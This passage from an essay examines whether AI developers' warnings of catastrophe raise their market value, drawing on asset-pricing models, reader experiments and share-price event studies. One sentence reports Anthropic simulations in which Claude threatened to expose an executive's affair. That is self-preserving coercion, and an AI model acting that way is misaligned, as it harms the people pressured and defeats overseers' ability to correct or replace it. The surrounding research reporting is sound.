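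The same arithmetic gives shareholders little reason to pay for safety. If the invented developer shifted one percentage point of probability from extinction to a flop, it would save about 80 million lives on average, but its own value would rise by only $2 billion. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued that markets are likely to underinvest in reducing such risks because the benefits go to the whole world and to future generations.

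### AI shares as insurance

Someone who expects AI to destroy their livelihood may buy AI shares because the dividends would grow as their wages disappeared. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. He reports an error in a later result about households that try to block AI, but the error does not affect the prices below.

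In the model, a sudden leap in AI, which Chen calls a singularity, raises the economy's total consumption by 50%. The typical household's share of that consumption halves because the gains go to owners of private AI companies, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. Dividends from publicly traded AI companies rise from 15% to 32% of all dividends. Because the economy also grows, these dividends are 3.2 times what they were. They arrive when the household is consuming less, and with the degree of risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it as before.

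In the model, when the yearly chance of such a leap is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. When the chance is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividend and other shares 13.3 times. A warning that raised households' estimate from 0.1% to 1% would lead people who fear what the companies are building to buy AI shares, and the price of those shares would more than double.

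The risk of extinction weakens the motive to buy AI shares as insurance, because insurance is useful only to survivors. If one leap in five killed everyone, AI shares would cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5. That is still about twice their price when a leap is less likely, so in this model a warning of both mass unemployment and some risk of extinction could easily raise the price of AI shares.

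The effect depends on households being unable to buy stakes in private AI companies. If they could, they could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra price would disappear. By that reasoning, each large developer that goes public slightly reduces the extra price of existing AI shares. A government promise to compensate people for lost wages would also reduce demand for this insurance.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred from technology companies' spending on data centres that those companies expect further leaps in productivity but cannot count on them. In their model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but it becomes so uncertain that the extra yearly return investors demand from shares over safe assets rises by about three percentage points. News that AI is powerful therefore raises the profits investors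 expect but lowers the price they will pay for any given stream of profits.

The main difference between the two models is whether the typical investor is poorer or richer after AI takes off. Chen assumes that the household loses a quarter of its consumption, so AI shares serve as insurance for it. An investor who expects to share in the boom already has enough exposure to it and would buy more AI shares only at a discount.

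### What governments and rivals might take

A warning may also persuade the state that a technology is too important to leave in private hands. Chow and colleagues list this among the reasons why share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. A government might nationalise a company that had built a transformative system. Senator Bernie Sanders argued in a 2026 article that the public should own half of the big AI companies. Some companies might also give up part of their profit voluntarily. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns.

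Suppose the first warning in the table leads investors to expect the state to take half of the $10 trillion. The company's value falls from $1.53 trillion to $1.03 trillion, slightly less than before the warning. If investors instead think the state is as likely to take half as to take nothing, the value is $1.28 trillion. The warning stops raising the company's value only when investors are 96% sure that the state will take half.

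Uncertainty about policy can lower a developer's value even when the expected rules are mild. A law on AI would affect every developer at once, so investors cannot avoid the risk by holding shares in several of them and may want a higher return for bearing it. Because a data centre is hard to convert to other uses, a company that does not know what the law will allow may wait before building one and lose ground to competitors abroad. But if investors expect regulatory capture, the prospect of new rules raises the value of large developers.

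Rivals can also take the payoff, because a company that advertises the power of its technology alerts them to it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Once the market in the model passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. News that the technology is powerful could then bring more money into the industry without making any one developer more valuable.

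### Costly signals and cheap talk

All these calculations assume that investors believe the warning. They have reason to believe it only if a company is more likely to issue it when it is true. According to signalling theory, this requires the warning to cost the company more, or gain it less, when it is false. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two drivers signal to avoid a collision. But every developer wants investors to think its models are powerful, so investors learn little when one merely says so.

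An expensive gesture does not always make a warning credible. Suppose that investors would add $50 billion to the value of any developer they believed had an exceptional model, and that a developer tries to convince them by refusing to sell its newest model because it is too dangerous. The developer gives up $20 billion in sales if the model is exceptional, but only $1 billion if it is mediocre, because few customers would have bought it. In either case, the $50 billion gain would exceed the lost sales if investors believed the developer, so a developer with a mediocre model has reason to bluff. Investors should therefore not treat the refusal as proof that the model is powerful.

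Letting outsiders test the model is more convincing than a warning, because a company with a mediocre model would risk being exposed. A company with an exceptional model loses some time and secrecy.

Refusing to sell a model is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone. Take two developers whose models outsiders have already found to be equally powerful. One believes its model would cause serious harm, for which it might face lawsuits, and the other believes its model is safe. The worried company loses less by holding back, because it also avoids the harm it expects. If the lost sales are larger than anything the publicity adds to its valuation, only a company that believes its own warning has a reason to hold back.

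A warning alone can also cost a company money if it prompts the government to act. If the hypothetical developer knew that its warning would lead the state to take half of the $10 trillion, it would expect to lose $20 billion by issuing it. Shareholders' interests could not explain a decision to issue the warning anyway. The intent claim is therefore most plausible when a company expects a warning to impress investors but not to prompt officials to act.

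### Extinction and interest rates

Fear of extinction should also change the price of loans that have nothing to do with AI, because people lend money in order to have more of it later. In a standard model, the interest rate on a safe loan is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where

- r is the real interest rate, the yearly return after inflation;
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting a year;
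- δ (delta) is the yearly probability of extinction;
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services;
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they grow richer, and also how much they dislike risk;
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

The formula comes from asking when a person is indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. The loan returns 1 + r dollars. The lender marks these down for impatience, multiplies by the probability 1 − δ of being alive to spend them, and adjusts for how much a dollar will matter next year. If G is next year's consumption divided by this year's, the adjustment is the average of G to the power −γ. The result has to equal one dollar:

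(1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × average of G^(−γ) = 1

Taking logarithms gives the formula for r if the logarithm of G follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ², and r and δ are small. Expected growth raises the rate because people who will be richer next year need to save less. Uncertainty lowers it because people save more in case things go badly.

Extinction risk raises the interest rate because saving is worth less to people who may not live to use the money. If impatience is 1%, growth is 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, γ is 2, and the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, the interest rate is 1 + 0.1 + 2 − 0.08, or about 3.0%. If a warning convinces everyone that the yearly risk is 1%, the rate rises by 0.9 percentage points to about 3.9%. The warning from Anthropic's Hubinger implies roughly that level of risk, since a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, comes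 to just over 1% a year.

An extra 0.9 points on the discount rate would cut the present value of a payment due in thirty years by about 24%, and that of a payment due in five years by about 4%. Investors who value AI developers for profits that may come decades from now should therefore mark them down more than companies that already pay large dividends.

Chow and colleagues used this theory to argue that interest rates can show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They defined AI that does what people want as transformative if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With γ equal to 1 and impatience of 1%, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise the interest rate from 2% to 31%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, so the forecast does not depend on knowing whether AI will turn out well.

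Faster growth has a less clear effect on share prices. It means larger dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If γ is greater than 1, the second effect is stronger and the average share price falls. An AI developer's shares could still rise if its profits grew much faster than the economy.

There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. They also cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which suggested that people saved less where they were more afraid of nuclear war. Both cases differ somewhat from extinction, because a dying person may save for their children, who would also die in an extinction, and many people expected to survive a nuclear war. Changes in how much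 individuals save also may not change interest rates across a whole economy.

Economists dispute the effect of growth on interest rates more than the effect of extinction. Chow and colleagues concede that growth might leave rates unchanged if people mainly want to be richer than their neighbours, or if a stream of new products keeps them wanting more. Extinction would raise rates in either case. Caleb Maresca of New York University goes further in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The mechanism, according to Andrews and Farboodi, is that AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds face falling wages and so want to save more.

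*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise real interest rates because companies will borrow to invest in it and workers, expecting higher wages, will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold inflation down, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

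Chow and colleagues first published their argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Since then, US bond yields have tended to fall around major AI releases. In the simplest version of the theory, this would mean that investors had come to expect lower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

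A clear rise in interest rates after a warning could mean that investors had begun to fear extinction or that they had begun to expect a boom. Comparing AI shares with other companies' shares would help to separate the two explanations. News that AI is powerful should raise the price of AI shares relative to the rest, while a general fear of extinction should have little effect on the relative prices of companies whose profits are equally far off. But Chen's worried households would also raise the relative price of AI shares, because they would buy them in the expectation of losing their wages.

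## Experiments on what people believe after reading a warning

If a warning raises a developer's value by making its technology look more powerful, people who hear the warning must come to believe in that power. Researchers can test this by giving people a warning to read and questioning them afterwards, but most who have done so asked how worried the readers became, not how powerful they thought the technology was. *VET* (Morris, 2026) proposes classifying public statements about AI separately by valence (whether AI is good or bad) and effectiveness (how well it works). The belief effect concerns effectiveness. An article about extinction could make a reader think much worse of AI without making them think it is more capable.

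### A packet of doomsday articles

The closest thing to a test of the belief effect is an experiment on another subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of AI. The other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that one sitting could change anyone's mind.

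The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three publications: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an article by Anthropic about simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. The packet therefore included a developer's own warning. It also contained claims about AI's power, including that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

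Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed answers if the text changed people's opinions, divided by their probability if it did not. The ratio is inverted when the evidence favours no change. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between a third and 3 as inconclusive.

After reading the packet, people judged AI's effect on society to be worse, by an average of 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The Bayes factor of 147,324 measures the strength of the evidence for this change, not its size. People also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 36.87). But the evidence favoured no change in their combined answers to six questions about AI matching or replacing humans, by a factor of 7.01. On average, they chose the answer in which AI matches or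 replaces people 20% of the time both before and after reading.

At face value, the packet made readers more pessimistic about AI but no more impressed by it, which counts against the belief effect. However, the combined score is only a rough measure of how capable readers think AI is, because some of the six questions ask what AI will be able to do and others ask what the reader would like. The packet could convince a reader that AI will outperform doctors and also make them want to keep a human doctor, and the two answers would cancel out.

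The separate answers show some sign of this. The share of readers who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by nine percentage points, while the share who would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment fell by six. Neither change was conclusive, though the first came close, with a factor of 2.60. On the two questions about competence alone, the share who thought AI would be at least as good as human doctors within 10 to 20 years fell by four points, and the share who thought the same about teachers rose by four. Judging by the published p-values, the experiment had too few readers (under a hundred) to reliably detect shifts smaller than around twelve points on questions like these, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on belief.

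The results for the neutral texts show another weakness in the measure. The packets about language models included part of OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's performance on hard tests to that of PhD students. Although this was promotion meant to make the product look capable, the combined score rose by only two points among people who read the version with human-like wording and fell by one point among people who read the plainer version. Since promotion hardly changed the score, a warning's failure to change it is weak evidence that warnings don't impress people.

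Hou and colleagues tested the Doomsday readers' answers only against the same readers' earlier answers, so in principle the change might have come from taking the survey twice. That is unlikely for the main result, because the neutral groups went through the same procedure and their opinion of AI's effect on society improved slightly, by between 0.05 and 0.13.

The same comparison helps interpret the answers about losing control of AI, on which the Doomsday result was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. For example, they first asked whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, by 0.29 to 0.41 among people who read about language models, and by about 0.7 among those who read about recommendation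 systems. The Doomsday packet probably made people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues did not report a formal test of the difference between groups.

### Capable of harm, or capable?

A much larger set of experiments found that warnings do make people think AI is more capable of causing catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences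 in writing style would not affect the answers.

Existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Both increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after the correction.

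This effect on belief is narrow. People who come to think a technology is more capable of harm need not think it is more capable of useful work, which is what investors pay for. The critics' argument therefore requires warnings to raise people's estimate of AI's ability in general. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that existential headlines raised even their estimate of AI's ability to cause other harms. The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms by 0.18 in the first experiment. In the third, the rise was 0.12 on the five-point scale, which was not significant after the correction, and there was no clear effect on the ten-point scale.

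The result is also harder to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person could therefore give a higher answer after becoming more pessimistic, without thinking AI was any more capable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment included a question on the "perceived power of AI", which is close to what the belief effect is about. The main article does not report the answers, but the data are public, so another researcher could look for the effect there without recruiting participants.

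### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the distraction argument. Their participants stayed worried about present harms after reading about extinction. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They thought both kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they happened.

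The one hint of distraction in the second experiment was that existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had more people, perceived impact rose by 0.11, a change small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

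The critics' complaint, however, is mostly about journalists, funders and governments. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI as human, treats the Zurich result as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

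The experiments also measured opinion just after people had read five headlines. Someone who follows the news may read about extinction every week for years and meanwhile see fewer articles about wrongful arrests. An experiment that gives each person one kind of headline and asks about both dangers straight away would not detect the effect of that reduced coverage.

### Giving the machine a mind

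Warnings about losing control often describe AI as having aims of its own, and Seymour objected to such descriptions on philosophical grounds. These descriptions might also make AI seem more powerful to readers by leading them to believe it has intentions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested part of this idea with videos of up to five minutes. One video explained how language models work, another presented them as tools, and a third presented them as possible social companions with intentions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion, and a control group watched no video.

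The 470 participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, though they changed other attitudes, such as trust. Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and found the same pattern, even though the public had become more familiar with AI.

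So a short message can change what people think an AI system is. No participant watched a warning, and the companion video was friendly, so the result shows only that one step in the critics' argument is possible. Someone could also believe that a chatbot can form intentions without believing that it can do an accountant's job.

In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, describing AI systems in human terms made almost no difference. They compared versions of the same articles, replacing phrases such as how models "think" with phrases about the underlying mechanisms. When they pooled the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the message's claims and measured different beliefs. But together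 the experiments suggest that critics should worry more about what a company claims its model can do than about its choice of words, at least over a single reading.

Hou and colleagues also had people describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and counted the human-like expressions in their descriptions. People who read the doomsday text used more of these expressions after reading it. The researchers called this strong evidence, but they reported a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

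### Newcomers and people who have heard it before

The economic argument depended on how much investors already know, because a warning cannot teach them about a power they already believe in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much prior knowledge matters. Audience members at a Harvard book event in March 2026 were surveyed before and after Nate Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin and questions from the audience.

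Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. (The question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.) The size of the change depended on how much people had heard before:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
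|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The totals are not a sound basis for generalising. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of them are in the results. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who had co-written both the book and the survey report. The finding that "experts" lowered their estimates is based on two people.

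People at different levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, but the newcomers' estimates changed most. This difference is more interesting than the totals because it is harder to explain by the audience's enthusiasm. If professional investors resemble the people who had already heard a great deal, another warning should change their beliefs little. However, an estimate of extinction risk doesn't directly measure perceived power. A listener might raise it after deciding that AI will be stronger than expected or harder to control.

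*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. Reading about safety may have changed their minds, but people who already thought AI was hard to control may also have been more interested in reading about it.

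### Alarm does not look like enthusiasm

In most experiments, people who read warnings wanted more control over the technology, whereas if the warnings worked as advertising, they should have wanted more of it. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 American adults a mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, health care, safety and education. Compared with people who had read only a definition of AI, they expected its effects to be worse by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to support its further development and somewhat more supportive of federal regulation. The article covered ordinary harms, so the results are better evidence of how people react to bad news about AI than of how they react to talk of extinction.

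Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did use catastrophic risk. It compared a frightening article with a hopeful one about reducing the risk, a mixture of the two, and no article. After the frightening article, 9% of people gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of those who read no article. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in development the most, while all three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the other two, which counts somewhat against the theory that an alarming warning sounds especially honest. But that theory is about companies admitting the dangers of their own products, and these articles did not come from such a company.

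People who campaign for AI regulation have found it hard to persuade the public with warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that existential risk performed worst of all themes in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. This fits the findings of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI risks. All the stories raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did.

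Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would mobilise people politically. A reader who isn't moved to act by a warning of extinction might still conclude that AI companies are building something extraordinary. But a warning that most people dismiss as remote is unlikely to be good advertising to the general public.

Customers' trust may matter more than their politics. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and unclear accountability. Both described the same achievement, so the comparison comes close to holding capability fixed while varying danger. People who read the version that stressed benefits trusted AI more. Because no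 one read a neutral version, the researchers cannot tell whether the benefits raised trust or the risks lowered it. In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and jobs and then used a chatbot. The optimistic article improved their view of the chatbot only indirectly, by making them less afraid.

One experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published before ChatGPT existed, tested opinions about developing, funding and banning AI, but did not ask about people's own money. People who read one sentence saying AI could bring social progress supported it more than people who read a one-sentence "Pandora's box" warning that mentioned the end of humanity. The differences were small. Support for developing AI was 55% after the warning, 59% after the positive message and 58% among people who read neither.

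Such opinions are weak evidence about private investment. A voter who opposes subsidising a dangerous technology might still buy shares in it, just as people who disapprove of tobacco sometimes own tobacco stocks.

### How to test belief and investment directly

No published experiment seems to have had people read a warning about AI and then judge what AI can usefully do, or decide how much of their own money to invest in the companies that make it. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run, and it has become easier since Anthropic went public, because ordinary people can now buy shares in a large developer whose main business is AI models.

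Researchers would need to vary what people read about a model's abilities separately from what they read about its dangers. They could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read a short account of what a model had done in independent tests, and the second would read the same account followed by an explanation of how those abilities could lead to catastrophe. The third would read about the catastrophe without the test results, and the fourth would read something unrelated. The crucial comparison is between the first two groups.

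To measure belief, the researchers could ask participants for forecasts about tasks unrelated to the catastrophe. Participants might estimate the chance that the model will pass an accountancy exam, or run a small online shop at a profit for a month, and earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus gives them a reason to report what they think instead of expressing alarm. A separate question about whether AI is good for society would show whether their opinion of its merits had moved in the opposite direction from their forecasts, as the individual answers in Hou and colleagues' experiment hint that it might.

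To measure willingness to invest, researchers could ask each participant to divide $100 among shares in AI developers, a fund that tracks the whole stock market, and government bonds. They would buy the chosen investments for one in twenty participants, selected at random, and give them the proceeds a year later. Since a general fear of extinction should affect all shares alike, a shift from the market fund into AI shares would be a response to something specific about AI. If people who read only about AI's abilities put $30 into AI shares, and people who also read about the danger put in $34, the warning would have brought in $4 more than an ordinary product announcement.

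The combination of the two measures would say more than either alone:

| Effect of adding the danger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher forecasts and more money in AI shares | The warning advertises power, as critics say. |
| Higher forecasts but no more money | People are impressed, but fear, disapproval or expected regulation offsets it. |
| More money but no higher forecasts | People may be insuring against losing their jobs, or expect rules that protect large developers. |
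| No change in either | The news of the model's abilities did all the work, and the warning added nothing. |
| Less money | Warnings cost developers investment. |

The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference that small could still matter in a market worth trillions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 6,400 people across their three experiments. The researchers could also warn some readers that the model is unreliable, to check whether people distinguish a powerful product from a faulty one.

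Researchers should then run the same experiment on professional investors, who control far more money than online survey panelists and have probably heard the warnings many times. If reading about the danger changed how the public allocated the $100 but not how professionals did, warnings could still make AI famous without making its developers more valuable.

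## How share prices moved when warnings were published

Professional investors rarely answer surveys, but when a warning changes their view of a company, their trades can move its share price. Economists look for such moves with event studies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares until November 2026, so most of the evidence comes from the share prices of their suppliers, backers and rivals.

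### How an event study works

A share may fall on the day of an announcement simply because most shares fell that day, and an event study removes this part of the move. The researcher collects the share's daily returns over a period before the event, often about 100 trading days, and fits a straight line relating them to the market's returns on the same days. The slope of the line, β (beta), is how many per cent the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. The intercept, α (alpha), is the share's average return on a day when the market stays still. The abnormal return is the part of the day's return that the line does not predict:

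abnormal return = return − (α + β × market return)

For a share with an α of 0 and a β of 1.2, the line predicts a fall of 1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the share actually falls 6%, its abnormal return is −4.8%.

Share prices also move on days without news, so the researcher compares the result with the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those have a standard deviation of 2%, a move of −4.8% is 2.4 standard deviations. If these returns followed a bell curve, a move at least that large in either direction would happen by chance on about 16 days in 1,000. Real share prices make large moves more often than a bell curve implies.

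News can leak early, and investors can be slow to react, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also more noise. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.5% over three days and about 5.3% over seven. A total of −4.8% is within one standard deviation of zero over seven days but not over three, so researchers should choose the window before they look at the prices.

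Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, ran a small event study of this kind on 31 companies. Eight sell services for old computer systems, as IBM does. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, whose average return Gong used as the benchmark instead of the market's. The table gives the average total over three days, from the day before each event to the day after.

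| Event in 2026 | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on using its coding tool to deliver services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: news that Anthropic's AI can modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks still use | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

None of these events was a warning of catastrophe. The study is evidence that investors reprice other companies when they learn what AI can do, which is a premise of the critics' argument, but it does not test whether a warning has the same effect.

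The measured loss also depends heavily on the start date. When Gong started the February window on the 24th, the service companies' loss shrank from 6.4% to 0.9%. About 5.5 points of the fall had therefore come on 23 February, when the television channel CNBC covered the news.

Gong calls the results exploratory. Another reason for caution is that shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so eight service companies' shares falling on the same day is much weaker evidence than eight independent falls. The comparison group is also exposed to AI news, since it includes Intuit, whose shares fell in the same month after Anthropic launched another product, and Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. If news of a powerful model lowers the comparison group's shares too, the formula understates how far the other companies' shares fell.

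### Nvidia and the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the day industry leaders published their one-sentence warning of extinction from AI, Nvidia became the first chipmaker to reach a market value of $1 trillion. Its shares gained as much as 7.7%, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Surge Results in Historic $1 Trillion Market Valuation* (2023). Because Nvidia supplies chips for AI, anyone who thinks such warnings raise share prices could cite that day as an example.

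Nvidia's rise on 30 May has a better explanation than the warning. *Nvidia's market capitalization tops $1T for the first time* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) reported that strong quarterly results the week before had helped to raise the share price by 26%. After that, a fairly ordinary daily gain was enough to take the company's value past $1 trillion. The shares opened at $405.95, just above the $404.86 needed, and later slipped back below it. Bloomberg attributed the rise to excitement about AI and put the gain since January at about 180%. That is an average of roughly 1% every trading day, so an event study fitted to those months would predict a rise on 30 May even without a warning.

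Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes occur together and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which was responsible. The statement may have raised or lowered Nvidia's share price. Nvidia's peak gain that day does not help determine which, because event studies normally use closing prices.

The open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, is even harder to test because it has no clear starting day. It is dated 22 March, but most newspapers reported it about a week later. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, so a window long enough to include everyone who learned of the letter would also include trades by investors who were still working out what GPT-4 was worth.

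### When the warning comes with a product

The Mythos episode of 2026 initially seems a much better test, because the warning was specific and the shares of an obvious group of companies fell at once. On Friday 27 March, Fortune reported on documents, accidentally exposed by Anthropic, that described an unreleased model as posing significant cybersecurity risks. By 15:15 GMT that day, shares in three large sellers of security software, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, had each fallen about 5.5% (ShareCompare, 2026).

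ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also fell, by about 1%. Nath's *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* (2026) reported that each of the three security companies fell about 6%. As in the worked example, which uses these figures, a β of 1.2 would give each company an abnormal return of about −4.8%. A fund that holds many security companies fell 4.5%, so its abnormal return would be about −3.3% with the same β. General market movement explains only a small part of either fall.

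The same story that reported the danger also included a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson that the model was "a step change" and the most capable the company had built, as quoted in *AI Disruption Back* (2026). Investors who sold security shares could have been reacting to either the danger or the spokesperson's statement.

Security shares fell, though they could have risen if investors had concluded only that hackers were about to become more dangerous, since they might then have expected companies to spend more on protection. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Stephens made roughly this argument, saying that models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. Digital Today attributed the decline to concern that AI companies' own tools would take business from existing security vendors.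 If this is right, investors saw Anthropic as a competitor and cared most about the news that its products were improving. The bank Berenberg doubted that this news was much of a surprise, since Claude could already find and fix flaws in code.

An earlier episode supports the same reading. At 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws and suggests fixes. The product launch included no talk of catastrophe, but security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The selling continued on Monday. The table compares returns on that Monday, on the day of the Mythos leak, and on the Thursday in April after Anthropic formally announced the model. The figures come from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), ShareCompare and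 CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The returns are raw, and those for the leak are from the middle of the trading day.

| | Code scanner, 23 February | Mythos leak, 27 March | Mythos announcement, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of serious danger? | No | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | nearly −10% | −5.4% | −7.5% |
| Zscaler | nearly −10% | −5.6% | −11.4% |
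| Palo Alto Networks | −3% | −5.5% | −3.9% |
| Average of the three | about −7.7% | −5.5% | −7.6% |

Share prices fell at least as much after the launch without a warning as after the two events with one. CrowdStrike lost nearly 17% in the four trading days to the close on Tuesday 24 February. Product news alone can evidently cause such falls, and nothing in the table suggests that the warnings made them worse.

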